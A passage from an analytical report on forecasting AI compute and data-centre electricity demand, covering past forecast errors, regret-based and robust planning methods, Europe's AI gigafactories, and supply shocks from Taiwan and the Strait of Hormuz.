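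Bruce Nordman and Alan Meier of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replied, with two co-signatories, that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts. At 12 hours a week, that is 94 kilowatt-hours a year. Office machines run longer, but they estimated that a PC, monitor and printer averaged 60 watts around the clock, or about 530 kilowatt-hours a year. They also thought the article had counted twice as many business PCs as there were.

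That December, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the assumptions in the report behind the article. Replacing them with measured data cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight, to roughly 36 TWh. Koomey (2000) then estimated in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* that all office, telecommunications and network equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3% of American electricity.

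Mills defended the numbers before Congress by pointing out that official statistics put most network hardware in a category called "other", which had reached over 300 TWh in commercial buildings. Koomey answered that almost two-thirds of this category was an accounting correction that made two sets of statistics agree. Mills also argued that Americans had bought more than $1 trillion of computing hardware in three years, and that every piece plugged into a wall. Koomey replied that spending on mainframes had risen over ten years while the power each one used had more than halved. The same objection applies to anyone who converts investment into gigawatts today.

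Total electricity demand provided a simpler check at the time. For computing to go from 13% to half of all electricity in ten years while other uses stayed flat, total American demand would have had to grow by 74%, or 5.7% a year. But growth had slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year afterwards, as the internet spread.

People kept repeating the claim anyway. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in American Scientist, searched for the origin of the 8% figure, and every source it found led back to Huber and Mills, so the repetitions added no evidence. Some details also changed. Huber and Mills's article forecast half the grid "within the next decade", but a summary by Berkeley Lab (2001), the critics' own institution, gave the period as two decades.

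#### A flat decade, then growth

Efficiency gains limited the growth in data centres' electricity use for longer than most people expected. In 2020 Eric Masanet and colleagues, including Koomey, estimated in the journal Science that the world's data centres handled 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity, about 205 TWh. The energy needed for each unit of computing had fallen by about 20% a year. This happened because servers improved, operators ran more work on each machine, and companies moved from small server rooms to large cloud sites that waste less power on cooling, a move each company can make only once.

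Growth then returned, and the IEA's figure of 415 TWh for 2024 is about double the 2018 estimate, although the two come from different models. Extending the 2010s trend from 2018 would have given about 214 TWh for 2024, roughly half the IEA's figure. American data centres tripled their consumption between 2014 and 2023, to 176 TWh or 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to a 2024 study from the Berkeley laboratory. That share is still far below the half that Huber and Mills projected, though it excludes the PCs and chip factories they counted.

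### Where the errors come from

The largest errors come from assuming that a surge will continue. Huber and Mills reported that web traffic was doubling every three months, a rate that would multiply it about a trillionfold in ten years. AI chips surged in 2023, when the compute added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia and Google sold roughly 1.3 million H100e that year. Two more years of growth at that rate would have brought sales to 46 million in 2025, over three times what the industry sold.

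Published error bars may not cover a change in the growth rate. In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year to quarterly sales since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By October, its estimate for the period since 2024 was about 2.5-fold a year, below that interval. The interval reflected uncertainty about a single constant rate, so it did not allow for the rate changing.

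Misjudging efficiency has led to errors in both directions. Dean assumed too much of it. Huber and Mills gave it too little weight, even though their article quoted an industry roadmap in which a leading chip would have 67 times as many transistors and run 4.5 times as fast within about a decade, while using only twice the power.

One of the clearest misses in Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 came from relying on an announcement. xAI had announced around $30 billion of spending on AI servers in 2025, which Dean converted into 1.3 million extra H100e. Added to the 200,000 it already had, that would have given xAI 1.5 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that it was using 600,000 to 700,000. The forecast was too low for Google, which ended the year with about 5 million H100e when Dean's figures imply 4 million. Errors like these partly cancel in a world total, but not for a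 utility in Memphis, where xAI builds its data centers.

Policy affects countries' shares of compute more than the world total. Dean assumed that American export controls would stay poorly enforced, and that the four largest Chinese technology companies would slip only from 9% to 8% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. In the month of the forecast, the United States extended its controls to the H20. Nvidia's sales of that chip fell from about 362,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 17,000 in the third, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute, not counting smuggled chips. Dean's starting estimate may explain part of the difference from the forecast. The lost H20 sales were equivalent to only 2% of world output in the first quarter, so a forecaster who checked only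 the world total would not have noticed the loss.

### How wide a range for 2030 should be

Dean's forecast gives a rough measure of how far off a careful forecast can be. It projected that the stock would grow about 2.2-fold a year across 2025 and 2026, but the latest estimates imply 2.7- to 2.8-fold. Estimated growth was therefore 1.24 to 1.3 times the projected factor each year. If growth exceeded a projection by that much in each of the four years to the end of 2030, the stock would be 2.4 to 2.9 times its projected size.

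If the central figure for 2030 is 500 million H100e, close to the Overflow scenario, a factor of 2.5 either way gives a range from 200 million to 1.25 billion. The low end is only slightly above the 170 million that the world would have if annual output stayed at 30 million. If output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would reach 2 billion, well above the range, so a planner who takes that possibility seriously needs a wider one.

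For gigawatts there is a second source of error. Dean's power per H100e for the whole stock at the end of 2026 is 0.73 kilowatts, while 60 GW for 50 million H100e makes 1.2, or about 1.65 times as much. If the errors in chips and in efficiency are independent, they combine as

exp √[(ln 2.5)² + (ln 1.65)²] ≈ 2.8.

Around a central figure of 200 GW, this gives a range of 70 to 570 GW. The low end is too low, because about 60 GW already exists and chip makers will keep producing chips. If output stays at its current level for four more years, the total would reach about 120 GW, assuming 0.5 kilowatts per H100e and unless many old chips retire. A range of 120 to 570 GW includes both McKinsey's central scenario and Europe 2031's forecast. One forecast's errors are weak evidence for any exact width, but strong evidence against a range of 10% or 20% around a single number.

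When a forecast matches events for a year or two, the match mostly reflects what its author knew about orders and factories at the start. The chips sold in 2025 came largely from production lines that already existed or were under construction in April of that year. If Dean's forecast is extended to 2030, the stock in that year depends instead on a limit on wafer supply that takes effect after 2027. Someone who expected no such limit would have made the same predictions for 2025 and 2026, so the results so far give no reason to prefer either view. Epoch AI's estimates for most chips are also uncertain by about 1.5-fold in either direction, far more than the gap between 18 and 20 million.

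A forecast that has matched the data for years can still turn out to be wrong. A 2010 forecast that data centres' electricity use would stay flat would have looked right for eight years, but by 2024 it would have been half the actual figure.

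## How do planners decide when scenarios disagree?

A planner who accepts a range of 120 to 570 GW for the world's AI capacity in 2030 still has to decide how much to build in one country. A plan that fits the middle of the range may do badly at both ends. Planners can instead start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails.

### Stress-testing a plan

The British government advises departments to check whether their plans still work in each of its five AI scenarios and where they fail, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Departments should then look for changes that help in several scenarios, and separate the changes they can make now from those that need other people's cooperation.

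Suppose a European country plans to have 5 GW of AI data centres by the end of 2030. In the Overflow scenario, countries outside the United States have a total of 99 GW, and the plan needs 5% of that. In the Rationing scenario they have 19 GW, and the plan needs more than a quarter of it. The plan fails in Rationing for lack of chips, so a bigger grid connection would not help. Signing a tenant before construction starts, and choosing one that already has chips on order, would limit the loss in Rationing and have little downside in Overflow.

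The government also suggests "backcasting", in which a team picks a future it wants and works back from 2030 to the steps needed today. For compute, the team soon finds deadlines that have already passed. If a power line takes six years, a country that needs it in December 2030 should have started by December 2024.

### Robust decision making

A plan that works in five scenarios may still fail in a sixth. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) at the RAND Corporation therefore proposed testing plans against hundreds to millions of computer-generated scenarios, a method they call robust decision making. A robust strategy performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, judged by the values of the different people involved, though it may not be the best in any single future.

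Analysts first sort the problem into four parts, which the next table applies to a national compute plan.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties outside the planner's control | Chip output, US export policy, demand for AI |
| Actions the planner can take | Permits, substations, subsidies, contracts |
| Relationships that link actions and uncertainties to results | A model of how much capacity opens, when and at what cost |
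| Measures of success | Idle capacity, unmet demand, electricity prices, compute under domestic law |

A model with four uncertainties and ten values for each has 10,000 futures, so testing 20 candidate plans in every future takes 200,000 runs. A computer searches the results for futures in which a favoured plan does badly. Planners then change the plan and run the search again.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on global economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. None of the fixed near-term strategies they tested was robust, including a "crash effort", so they turned to strategies that adapt to new information. One had a "safety valve". *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes this, for climate policy, as a mechanism that makes sure emissions fall but stops the cuts from becoming too expensive.

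The method's main weakness is that its results depend on the model's assumptions. If the model assumes that Taiwan's factories keep working, none of the runs will include a shutdown, however many there are. Succeeding in 80% of the runs also doesn't mean that a plan has an 80% chance of success, because the analysts chose which futures to generate.

### A regret table

Planners often compare options by regret, which is how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision for the future that occurs. For example, a government might be able to prepare sites and power for 2, 5 or 10 GW, while demand could turn out to be 2, 5 or 10 GW. Each unused gigawatt counts as a loss of 1 unit and each missing gigawatt as a loss of 2. If the government prepares 5 GW and demand is 10 GW, it is 5 GW short and loses 10 units. Preparing 10 GW would have lost nothing, so the regret is 10.

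The last two columns average the regrets, using the weights for constrained, trend and accelerated growth from before and after a fast 2027.

| Capacity prepared | Demand 2 GW | Demand 5 GW | Demand 10 GW | Largest regret | Average, weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Average, weights 0.07, 0.57, 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | 0 | 6 | 16 | 16 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| 5 GW | 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **2.9** | 3.8 |
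| 10 GW | 8 | 5 | 0 | **8** | 4.9 | **3.4** |

A government that wants to minimize its maximum regret prepares 10 GW. One that trusts the first set of weights prepares 5 GW, and would switch to 10 GW if growth is fast in 2027.

The choice between 5 and 10 GW depends on a single number. With *a*, *b* and *c* as the probabilities of low, middle and high demand, 10 GW has the lower average regret when

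8*a* + 5*b* < 3*a* + 10*c*, which means *c* > 1/3.

The updated weight on high demand is 0.36, just above this threshold. An analyst who thinks a memory glut could follow a fast 2027 would put it at 0.32, and 5 GW would remain the better choice. Forecasters can't reliably distinguish 0.32 from 0.36, but the difference hardly matters here because the two choices have almost the same average regret near the threshold (3.7 and 3.9 with the more cautious weights).

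Choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret requires no probabilities, but the choice stays the same even if the chance of high demand is one in a thousand. It is also sensitive to the costs. If a missing gigawatt cost less than 1.6 units instead of 2, planners using this rule would choose 5 GW.

The example is simplified. A government that could choose any amount would prepare about 7.3 GW, which cuts the largest regret to 5.3. Demand may also depend on supply, since a country with spare power can attract tenants. A single cost figure doesn't show who pays; households may pay for an unused power line through their bills, while companies bear the cost of missing compute. Most importantly, the table assumes that the government makes the whole decision today.

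### Committing in stages

A data centre takes two to three years to build, and a transmission line takes four to eight. For a data centre to open at the end of 2030, construction can start as late as the end of 2027 if it takes three years, or the end of 2028 if it takes two. A transmission line begun now would be ready between the end of 2030 and the end of 2034. The grid operator therefore has to commit before the developer does, with less information about demand.

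The four forecasting questions about Overflow and Rationing will be answered by the end of 2028, which is too late to start work on a power line for 2030. But the grid operator can start earlier with the slow and relatively cheap work, such as choosing a route and getting permits, and decide later whether to build it.

In the regret example, suppose the government prepares 5 GW and pays 1 unit for permits and a route for another 5 GW. It builds the second half only if a signpost, such as the volume of signed leases in mid-2028, points to high demand. If the signpost is always right and the second half opens on time, regret is 4 with low demand and 1 with middle or high demand. The largest regret falls to 4 and the average, using the original weights, falls to 1.9, which is better than any choice in the table.

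Real signposts can mislead. If this one is wrong with probability *e*, whatever the true demand, the average becomes

1.9 + 6*e*.

Staging then beats a simple 5 GW plan only if the signpost is wrong less than one time in six. The worst case also gets worse, because if the government pays for the permits and then misses high demand, its regret is 11, compared with a maximum of 8 for building 10 GW at once. With the weights after a fast 2027, staging beats any fixed plan if the error rate is below about 32%.

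A staged plan also needs to specify the threshold, the date and the action in advance, for example that construction starts if tenants have signed for 4 GW by June 2028. Otherwise officials can reinterpret a disappointing number.

Grid operators can also gain time by offering "non-firm" connections, as the IEA suggests. These let a data centre connect sooner if it agrees to draw less when the grid is short of power. Batteries make this easier, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of them by 2030. It also recommends tariffs that allocate the cost of grid upgrades fairly. A tariff that charges developers for capacity they reserve but don't use would reduce the loss to households and discourage speculative requests.

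### Europe's AI gigafactories

The European Commission faces this kind of decision over the five AI gigafactories it proposed in April 2025, which are large computing clusters for training and running the most advanced models. Each would have at least 100,000 H100 equivalents, and a €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the capital costs. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a brief for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and interface, a think tank, examined who would use the gigafactories.

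A gigafactory of the minimum size needs only about 0.15 GW, including cooling, at the efficiency of recent sites. Five of them would have 500,000 H100e in total, or 1% of the roughly 50 million sold worldwide by the end of 2026. They may be larger, because €20 billion is a third of the €60 billion total, which comes to €12 billion per site, while a site of the minimum size would cost only $5 billion at the New Carlisle campus's $50,000 per H100e. Even at twice the minimum size, all five would add only about 1.5 GW to the 56 GW in Europe 2031's ambitious branch.

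Sieker describes two ways in which the sites could find enough users.

| | Anchor customer | Many clients |
|---|---|---|
| Users | One or a few leading AI developers | Companies, start-ups and researchers |
| What has to be true | A developer with very large needs commits to the site | Many smaller users together fill it |
| Main obstacle | Europe has only one such developer, Mistral | Private cloud companies are often cheaper |
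| Effect on the original aim | The site trains frontier models | The site probably no longer trains them |

Sieker counted models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to see who needs clusters of this size. By October 2025 there were 36, of which American developers had trained 28 and Mistral two. Mistral had already agreed with Fluidstack, a cloud company, on a French campus planned to reach about 1 GW by 2028, so it may have little need for a publicly funded site.

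Sieker considers the many-clients model more realistic. Neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would undercut a gigafactory on price, so the gigafactory should compete on services such as training, ready-made software and technical support. Some leading neoclouds, including Nebius and Nscale, are European, which weakens the argument that customers need a public site to keep their work under European control. The brief recommends that applicants estimate their future workloads and show commitments such as letters of intent, set goals that match Europe's AI industry, and explain what they offer that private providers do not.

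The two scenarios are more useful for finding weak assumptions than for sizing the sites, because Sieker doesn't estimate how much compute the smaller users would need. Rental prices for AI chips rose in early 2026, so a half-empty site looked less likely than it had in October 2025. A glut of chips could reverse that before the gigafactories open.

When the brief appeared in October 2025, the Commission had called for expressions of interest but still had to review full proposals, which leaves room to fund a site in stages. The Commission could approve land and power for a large site, fund the first 100,000 H100e, and release money for more chips only as customers sign contracts. Letters of intent are weaker signposts than contracts, because a company can write one without promising to pay.

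### Shocks that trends do not contain

All the growth paths in earlier sections assume that Taiwan's factories keep working. Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and industries that directly use chips account for 5.3% of global value added, or almost $6 trillion.

In October 2026 Epoch AI modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. The model uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. If chips make up 3% of a carmaker's costs, and electronic parts that are 30% chips make up another 20%, the carmaker's total exposure is 3% + 6% = 9%. China assembles much of the world's electronics, which probably explains part of the difference.

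The 2.7 figure describes exposure to chip shortages in general, and AI compute could behave differently. If Taiwan's exports stopped for two years from the start of 2029 and factories elsewhere made up none of the loss, the world's stock in Overflow would stay near 175 million H100e instead of reaching 494 million. If China also kept making its own chips and its memory output grew tenfold from 2026, it would have about 11% of the world total at the end of 2030 instead of 4%. Its share would probably be lower than 11%, because a war would probably also cut off some of the foreign machines and memory that its factories use. Still, China's share of AI compute could rise even as its wider economy suffered more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* likewise argues that a conflict in the Taiwan Strait would threaten the future of America's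 AI industry.

American chip makers also depend on China. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that more than 5% of their equipment and materials come from there, and China has about 90% of the rare earths that chip production requires. Even a small input can stop a factory if nothing can replace it. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) describes self-sufficiency as unrealistic and recommends more diverse suppliers, second sources that manufacturers have already tested, mineral reserves and selected new factories. A reserve is a typical robust measure because it prevents a large loss in a few futures, even though it has no benefit in most.

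#### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war with Iran caused a different kind of shock in 2026. From the end of February, most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped, which cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium. On 10 April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) assessed what would happen if the closure lasted many more months.

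| Part of the supply chain | Risk of disruption | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in East Asia | Low | They can outbid other users for power and helium |
| Data centres in the United States | Low | The country produces more gas than it uses |
| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | Medium | Expensive power could stop planned projects |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Medium to high | Attacks, and fear of future ones |
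| Investment from the Gulf | High | Lost oil and gas revenue |

Chip factories get a low rating because their profits could absorb much higher electricity prices. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, roughly 3% of its revenue. A tenfold price rise would add costs of about 27% of revenue, which its operating margin of more than 50% could cover. By comparison, gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. Existing data centres are also fairly safe, since each year an H100 uses around $1,000 of electricity and rents for more than $15,000. Planned sites are more vulnerable, because a cloud company with thin margins may cancel if total costs rise by 10–20%.

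Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) was gloomier two weeks later, warning that the Iran war could reduce supplies of the industrial inputs chip makers need. Chip output has so far matched Epoch AI's view. Shipments of Google's chips, for example, kept growing through the third quarter. The reported changes to the Abu Dhabi campus fit Epoch AI's warning about the Gulf. Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* expects the Gulf states to keep building despite tighter finances.

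Epoch AI's reasoning does not apply to a Taiwan crisis. High profits let a chip maker pay more for gas, but they do not help if its factories are damaged or its ships cannot leave port. Planners can treat a shock like Hormuz as a higher cost within the existing scenarios, but they need a separate scenario for a Taiwan crisis.

### Can a vivid scenario do harm?

Lempert and colleagues think stories are the best way to help people imagine a future unlike the present, but expect any small number of them to be wrong. Readers may still remember one story and plan around it, especially because an event seems more likely when it is given a plausible cause. In the regret example, a gripping story about a country short of compute would only have to raise the weight on high demand from 0.2 to just over a third for the government to double what it builds. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the effect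 of a plausible cause with short descriptions of single events, so their results don't show how strongly a long scenario affects professional planners.

*AI 2027* has two endings, one with a race and one with a slowdown, and invites readers to write alternatives. Having more than one ending helps, but the two share the same story until late 2027, including the same growth in compute, so for a grid operator they are almost a single scenario.

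Some scenarios also promote a policy. Europe 2031 describes what Europe could gain from a more ambitious compute policy, and IFP's export scenarios come from an organisation that favours strict controls. Such aims influence which futures an author develops in detail, though they don't make the arithmetic wrong. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, limits this problem by stating which outcome is more likely. It compares a transactional American approach to China with strict enforcement of chip controls, and says that a middle path is more likely than either, so readers know not to treat the extremes as forecasts.

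A more serious worry is that a story about a race between the United States and China will convince each government that the other won't stop. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, defends the American lead in the group's *AI 2027* scenario on the grounds of compute. The best chips come from TSMC, which depends on equipment from America and its allies, and Washington can tighten export controls once it takes the possibility of an arms race more seriously. Current estimates of China's share of compute support the first part of this argument, but the argument doesn't address whether describing a race encourages one. An official in Washington could take the same passage as a reason to tighten controls, and one in Beijing as a reason to spend more on lithography. *AI 2027* states that it is not a recommendation, but it could still encourage a race without being intended to.

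The United States began restricting chip exports in 2022, well before *AI 2027* appeared, so the scenario did not start the competition, though it may reinforce it. Before publishing, authors could take a useful precaution from the British guidance and ask how people in other parts of the world would read their scenario.

### Checks for a published scenario

A planner can test most scenarios with the figures they contain and a few outside ones.

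- Write down the unit, date and coverage of every total. A forecast of 100 GW for chips alone means about 200 GW for whole data centres.
- Recalculate the final figure from the starting point and growth rates. If it doesn't match, the author has probably left out an assumption, such as how quickly old chips retire.
- Convert the total into chips, dollars and gigawatts. A path that looks modest in one unit may need an implausible amount of another.
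- Raise and lower the growth factor by a quarter each year and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, a more precise forecast is not worth waiting for.
- List the futures that are missing, especially a collapse in demand or an interruption in Taiwan.
- Trace the data. Two forecasts that both rely on Epoch AI's chip counts are not independent confirmation of each other.
- Remove the author's preferred policy and ask whether the rest of the story still makes sense.
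- Look for a dated, measurable event that would count against the scenario, and for the author's record on earlier ones.
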